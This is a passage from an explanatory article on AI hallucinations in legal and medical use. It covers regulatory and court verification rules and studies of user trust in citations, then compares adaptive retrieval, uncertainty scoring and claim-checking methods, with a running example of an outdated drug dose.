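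For these systems, the Act describes the purpose of the logs, such as identifying risks, but does not list retrieved passages or confidence scores. It specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, whose logs must record the database used for the comparison. A citation alone would not meet the logging duty. But a log might comply without containing everything the taldorine investigator needs, and a patient may sue long after six months have passed.

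The Act originally set August 2026 as the date its requirements would apply to most high-risk systems, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so developers should check the amended text for the dates in force.

### What courts and bar associations expect

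A court can check a brief without the software's records because it can look up the cases. In *Farris*, the judges compared the brief with the real opinions. Records matter more when a court has to decide who was at fault. Demir describes a federal case from October 2026, *Mercante v. Tarzia*, in which the author of several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Without such an admission, a log could show whether the tool invented a proposition or the lawyer added it.

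The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is advisory and applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. How much a lawyer has to verify depends on the tool and the task, but before filing anything in court, she has to review the analysis and the citations. She also has to correct misstatements and add any controlling authority the draft left out, so a brief can fall short even if all its citations are real and accurate.

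Texas has proposed a more specific rule. Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), anyone who signs a filing represents that they have reviewed it and verified its accuracy, including that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Unlike the signer's representation that the filing is not groundless or in bad faith, this one is not limited to "the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", so a lawyer who filed an error after trusting a reputable tool would apparently still be in breach. However, judges must presume good faith, and any sanction must be proportionate.

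The proposal applies whether or not the signer used AI. It is not meant to cover disagreements about how to interpret or apply a real case, so an exaggerated reading of a genuine opinion might not break the rule, though an invented quotation clearly would. This gap could be significant, because 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir counted in Charlotin's database involve a real authority that does not support the claim. The court expected the rule to take effect on October 1, 2026. In early September, the Supreme Court of Texas' *Rules Advisories* still listed only the preliminary approval, and Demir's paper, written in October, also calls the rule a proposal.

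California has separate rules for courts and lawyers. Rule 10.430, in force since September 2025, requires courts to adopt policies on their own use of generative AI. Demir notes that these policies must address hallucinated output. The rule doesn't regulate what lawyers file.

The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* would add a comment to the rule on competence, requiring lawyers to independently review and verify anything that AI produces and apply their own professional judgment to it. The amendments began with an August 2025 letter from the California Supreme Court, which also asked the State Bar to consider AI agents that work without human prompting. A change to the rule on honesty toward courts would spell out "the obligation to verify the accuracy and existence of cited authorities", as Pfefferkorn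 (2026) quotes it in *Comment to the California State Bar on AI-related proposed ethics rule changes*.

These amendments are not yet binding. According to Demir, a comment period closed in August 2026, but the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page gives a deadline of January 12, 2027. State lawmakers have also voted for a bill to restrict lawyers' use of generative AI (World IP Review, *California votes for law to restrict use of genAI by lawyers*). Carolino (2026) reports in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* that the law firm Holland & Knight considers California one of the first states to regulate this use explicitly.

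Connecticut's judges now require lawyers and people representing themselves to independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces. Those who don't may lose their case as a sanction, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. The federal appeals court for the 10th Circuit requires a human to review every filing that uses AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). Florida's Supreme Court issued a rule on AI hallucinations in court filings in June (Rabb, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*). The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved in October, include a guideline on verifying AI-assisted work.

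The rules make the person who signs a filing responsible for checking it, so a high confidence score from the software doesn't excuse a lawyer from reading the cases.

### Do readers open the sources?

All these rules depend on people checking, and we have good reason to doubt that they usually do. The FDA warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. In March 2025, Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked a source link in it about 1% of the time. Most of the searches were everyday ones, so lawyers and doctors may well check more often.

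Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. Those who opened the citations trusted the answers less, although people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to open them.

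Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found a more encouraging result in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, but participants relied less on wrong answers that came with sources. Ding and colleagues asked how much people trusted an answer, while Kim and colleagues tested whether people relied on it. Neither experiment observed doctors or lawyers at work.

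Even a doctor who opens taldorine's old leaflet will find 40 mg there, so she also needs a link to the current label.

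## Can internal signals and retrieval be combined?

Developers combine internal signals with retrieval in three main ways. A system can search only when the model seems uncertain, search every time and then score the answer's uncertainty, or split the answer into claims and check each one against sources. Searching only when the model seems uncertain requires the fewest searches, but a confident false answer never triggers one.

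### Searching only when the model is uncertain

Retrieval is useful when it removes more uncertainty than it adds, according to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). *Adaptive retrieval* tries to search only in those cases. One of the earliest methods is FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*. It works one sentence at a time:

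1. The model drafts the next sentence without looking anything up for it.
2. Software checks the probability of every token in the draft. If none is below a threshold *θ*, it keeps the sentence.
3. If any token is below *θ*, software turns the draft into a query and searches.
4. The model rewrites the sentence with the retrieved documents in its prompt.

An error in the draft can lead the search to the wrong pages. For example, if the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, the query may return pages about that university instead of the University of Delaware, where he studied. FLARE therefore deletes the low-probability words from the query or replaces the query with a question about them. This helps only if the model gave the wrong words a low probability.

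In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to trigger searches itself. GPT-4 labelled thousands of examples by whether outside documents would improve the answer. A second model learned from these labels and added similar ones to a larger set of training text. The final model, trained on that text, writes the labels as special tokens within its answer. When it writes the "retrieve" token, software fetches several passages and the model writes a continuation from each. The model then labels each passage's relevance, whether it supports the continuation, and how useful the continuation is. Software keeps the best-scoring continuation. A developer can make the model search more often by lowering the probability threshold at which the "retrieve" token triggers a search.

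SeaKR, from Yao, Qi and colleagues (2024), uses hidden states instead. It samples 20 continuations, compares their hidden states at the final token, and searches if these differ too much. It then tries the top three passages separately and keeps the one that makes the model most certain. In the paper's tests, choosing passages this way improved the answers more than the search trigger did. For taldorine, this method could choose the old leaflet, which matches the model's memory and would probably make the model more certain than the new leaflet would.

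### Do simple measures work as well?

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared eight adaptive methods, including FLARE and SeaKR, with 27 general uncertainty measures. In the simple systems, the model answers from memory, software computes a score such as the average entropy of the tokens, and a small classifier uses the score to decide whether to search once. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. These are the percentages of answers that contained the reference answer:

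| Dataset | Never search | Always search | Best simple measure | Best complex method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 49.6 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 29.8 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 66.6 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 43.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 45.6 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 14.0 |

On the top three datasets, where most questions need only one fact, simple measures did about as well as the complex methods and took much less computation. The best complex method on TriviaQA was DRAGIN, which also uses token probabilities. It called the model 4.1 times and searched 2.1 times per question, compared with 1.3 calls and 0.3 searches for the best simple measure. The call counts seem to exclude the repeated samples that some simple measures need, so the real difference in computation may be smaller.

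The questions in the other three datasets combine several facts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues call the results there comparable, which understates the 7-point gap on 2WikiMultihopQA. The simple systems search at most once, but such questions often need several searches. The main simple measures also triggered a search for at least 90% of these questions, so they hardly differed from always searching.

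A method can score well even if its retrieval trigger is poor. DRAGIN's AUROC for identifying questions the model could not answer alone was between 0.46 and 0.58, so its good results probably came from searching repeatedly. The five main simple measures scored between 0.57 and 0.74, better but still far from reliable. All these results come from one fairly small model.

### The errors that never trigger a search

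Suppose a model searches only when an internal signal flags its answer, and 100 of its answers are wrong. Sixty of these wrong answers vary when someone repeats the question, and the other 40 stay the same. The signal flags 50 of the varying errors and 4 of the consistent ones. The remaining 46 errors never trigger a search, and 36 of them (78%) are consistent.

If every search corrects the answer, searching only when the model is uncertain lowers the error rate from 10% to 4.6%. But this method misses errors the model makes with high confidence. For example, the model is confident that taldorine's maximum daily dose is 40 mg, so the system never searches for the new leaflet that would correct it.

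A stricter threshold would catch more of the consistent errors, but it would also trigger many unnecessary searches. Suppose the signal left 800 right answers unflagged, and they looked just as certain as the 36 consistent errors. To catch 18 of those errors, the system would also have to run searches on about 400 of the right answers. A correctness probe might do better, since Phillips and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between its scores and semantic entropy (0.34 to 0.54, depending on the model). But the probe learns from an answer key, which may also be out of date.

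A system can also decide when to search based on the training text instead of the model's confidence. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts how often the names in a question appear in a collection of 4 trillion tokens. If the average is below 1,000, it searches before the model answers. It also checks each sentence the model writes, and searches if the sentence links two names that never appear near each other in the collection.

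On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 55.2% to 66.4%, using an average of 0.93 searches per question. FLARE reached 63.4% with 2.79 searches, and DRAGIN did no better than the model alone. On another dataset, the methods based on internal signals did worse when the names were very common, probably because the model was overconfident about them.

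Counting names works well for obscure facts, but taldorine appears often in the training text, and often next to "40 mg", so it would pass both checks. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed collection can't give useful counts for anything that emerges later.

A better approach is to also search based on question type or stakes. A hospital could require a search for every question about a dose, and a law firm for every question about current law, however confident the model is. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions are of these types and account for 30 of the 36 missed consistent errors. Searching for all 200 would reduce the number of errors not checked by a search from 46 to at most 16.

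Adaptive-RAG, one of the complex methods in the comparison above, trains a small model to sort questions by complexity and choose between no search, one search and several. A question about a maximum dose is simple, so the model might not search even when the dose should be checked. A hospital would therefore need its own categories. Someone also has to predict which facts are likely to change, and will sometimes be wrong.

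### Searching every time, then scoring the answer

A system that always searches doesn't have to decide when to search, but it still needs good retrieval. In *URAG* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B scored 45% on a set of health claims without retrieval. One retrieval method raised this to 53% and another lowered it to 37%. An uncertainty score could in principle warn the user when the search has gone badly.

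Existing uncertainty scores combine poorly with retrieval. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) found that adding almost any passage makes a model look more certain. With Mistral-7B, the paper's version of semantic entropy averaged 5.66 without a passage, 3.73 with an irrelevant one and 3.26 with the right one, so the irrelevant passage produced about 80% of the drop that the right one did. Uncertainty also tended to fall, when it should have risen, if the model kept a wrong answer that the passage contradicted.

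Their remedy multiplies the uncertainty by 1.2 − *α*, where

*α* = 0.05*E* + 0.05*R*₁ + 0.9*R*₂.

*E* measures whether the model gives the same answer with and without the passage. *R*₁ measures how well the passage supports the answer given without it, and *R*₂ measures how well it supports the answer given with it. All three run from 0 to 1. With the best support checker, using these scores raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by 6 to 9 points on three datasets. Most of the weight is on *R*₂, so the improvement comes mainly from checking the answer against the passage.

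The method assumes that the passage is correct. If the search returns taldorine's old leaflet and the model answers 40 mg both times, *α* is 1 and the uncertainty shrinks to a fifth. If the search returns the new leaflet and the model still answers 40 mg, *α* is 0.05 and the uncertainty is multiplied by 1.15. But when all the sampled answers agree, ordinary semantic entropy is 0 and stays 0 after multiplication. A system should therefore report a contradiction between answer and source as a separate warning.

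Searching can also inflate stated confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 3 billion weights on questions that it got wrong with and without tools. On Natural Questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 88% without search, 90% when the prompt let it search, and 95% after training to use search. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a tool for running code lowered confidence from 97% to 87% after similar training, probably because code gives definite feedback, while a search returns plausible text whether or not it helps. Rewarding the search model for accurate confidence during training cut its calibration error by up to 68%.

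### Checking each claim against sources

An answer about taldorine might give the dose, a side effect and a warning, and a single score can't show which of them is wrong. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) score claims separately in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The system retrieves passages, the model answers, and a language model splits the answer into single claims. A support checker then estimates the probability *F* that the passages support each claim. The final score is

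*P*(true) = *F* × *P*(true | supported) + (1 − *F*) × *P*(true | unsupported).

For long answers, the supported term uses the probability of the claim's tokens with the passages in the prompt. The unsupported term uses the probability of the same tokens without the passages, because an unsupported claim presumably came from the model's memory. A calibration step adjusts both terms using claims that people or software have labelled true or false. This method detected factual errors better than existing ones, and it doesn't penalize a true claim merely because the passages leave it out.

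It can still miss the taldorine error. Suppose that the new leaflet is in the prompt, but the model answers 40 mg from memory. The leaflet does not support that dose, so *F* might be 0.05. If the supported term is 0.9 and the model's memory gives the dose a calibrated probability of 0.95, the score is

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.95.

The claim looks almost certainly true, although the leaflet contradicts it. The formula treats a contradicted claim like one the passages never mention. A safer checker would use three labels (supported, contradicted and not mentioned) and send every contradicted claim to a person, whatever its probability.

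That person will see many false alarms. Fadeeva and colleagues used GPT-4o with web search to label each claim in their test set. About 90% of its "true" labels were right, but only about 40% of its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were. In the cardiology test described earlier, the checker also rejected many correct claims. Automatic checking is therefore more useful for choosing which claims to review than for rewriting them.

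### When none of the candidates is right

A search may return several plausible cases but miss the right one. Demir's legal test, described earlier, covers this situation using CaseHOLD, a dataset built from US court opinions. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct reply was "none of these".

When the right holding was missing from the list, six generative models, which write their answers as text, still chose a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of cases. The decision model Jev did so in only 30% of cases, but it abstained on 26% of the questions where the right holding was listed, compared with fewer than 8% for every generative model. The generative models used little or no reasoning, so other settings might give different results.

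On the 3,720 questions kept for this test, Gemini alone gave a wrong citation 18.4% of the time. Accepting its answer only when the decision model pplx-decider agreed cut wrong citations to 9.4% and added only about 1% to the cost. However, unnecessary reviews, in which a person has to check a question even though the right holding was listed, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Pairing GLM 5.3 Flash with pplx-decider gave a wrong citation 12.8% of the time, at about a ninth of Gemini's cost.

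The two models still made the same wrong choice in about half of the cases where Gemini was wrong, so their agreement is far from proof that an answer is correct. The 12.7% figure also understates the lawyers' work, because it excludes questions they would review when no listed holding was right.

This experiment does not test live retrieval, because the models chose among supplied holdings and could not search for the missing case or open the full opinion. Demir also notes that authority can be missing in other ways, such as when a court has overruled the case or the case comes from the wrong jurisdiction.

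### Choosing the operating point

A system's *operating point* is its balance between errors, reviews and searches, usually set by a threshold. In Demir's test, requiring agreement prevents 9.0 wrong citations per 100 questions but adds 9.7 unnecessary reviews, so it is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review.

The best choice depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review, and the ratios used here are only examples. When the two were treated as equally bad, a decision model alone did nearly as well as any combination. When a wrong citation was treated as five times worse, a combination was best for every pair of models. At ten times worse, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less.

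Similar reasoning can decide when to search. Let *p* be the chance that the model's answer is wrong, *f* the chance that a search corrects a wrong answer, and *h* the chance that it spoils a right one. If a wrong answer causes a loss *L* and a search costs *c*, searching is worthwhile when

*p* *f* *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) *h* *L*.

Suppose that a search costs 5 cents, corrects 90% of wrong answers and makes 0.1% of right ones wrong. For a trivia question where an error costs $1, the system should search if *p*, the probability that its answer is wrong, is above about 5.7%. For a drug dose where an error costs $10,000, it should search if *p* is above about 0.11%. If a less reliable source makes 2% of right answers wrong, the threshold for the dose rises to about 2.2%. For high-stakes questions, the quality of the source therefore matters much more than the price of the search.

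*p* has to include the chance that the dose has changed since training, which an internal signal can't measure. A hospital could estimate that chance from how often drug labels change. If the hospital based *p* only on the model's confidence, it would not look up taldorine under the formula.

### When outside search is not possible

Saving time or computation is rarely a good enough reason to skip a search when an error could injure someone. Min and colleagues point out that an unnecessary search takes only a little time, while an undetected error gives the user a wrong answer. An uncertainty check can even take more computation than the search it avoids. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' comparison, SeaKR called the model about 10 to 15 times per question. If delay is the problem, a hospital can search for current doses in advance and store them in a small database that takes almost no time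 to query.

Confidentiality often rules out sending text to an outside service, but not retrieval itself. A hospital can download every public drug leaflet and search the copies on its own computers, which reveals nothing about a patient. It has to update the copies regularly, or it will recreate the taldorine problem. A doctor can also search the web for the drug's name and maximum dose without including patient details.

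A law firm can use a local model, like the one Demir trained to imitate Jev, to check which holdings need review. Demir suggests collecting the training probabilities on published opinions, so the vendor never sees a client's documents. The firm should still test the local model on its own work.

If no current documents are available, the system can use internal signals to withhold uncertain answers, but it should also withhold confident ones on subjects that change. For taldorine, it could tell the doctor when the model's training data ends and direct her to the regulator's current leaflet instead of giving a dose.
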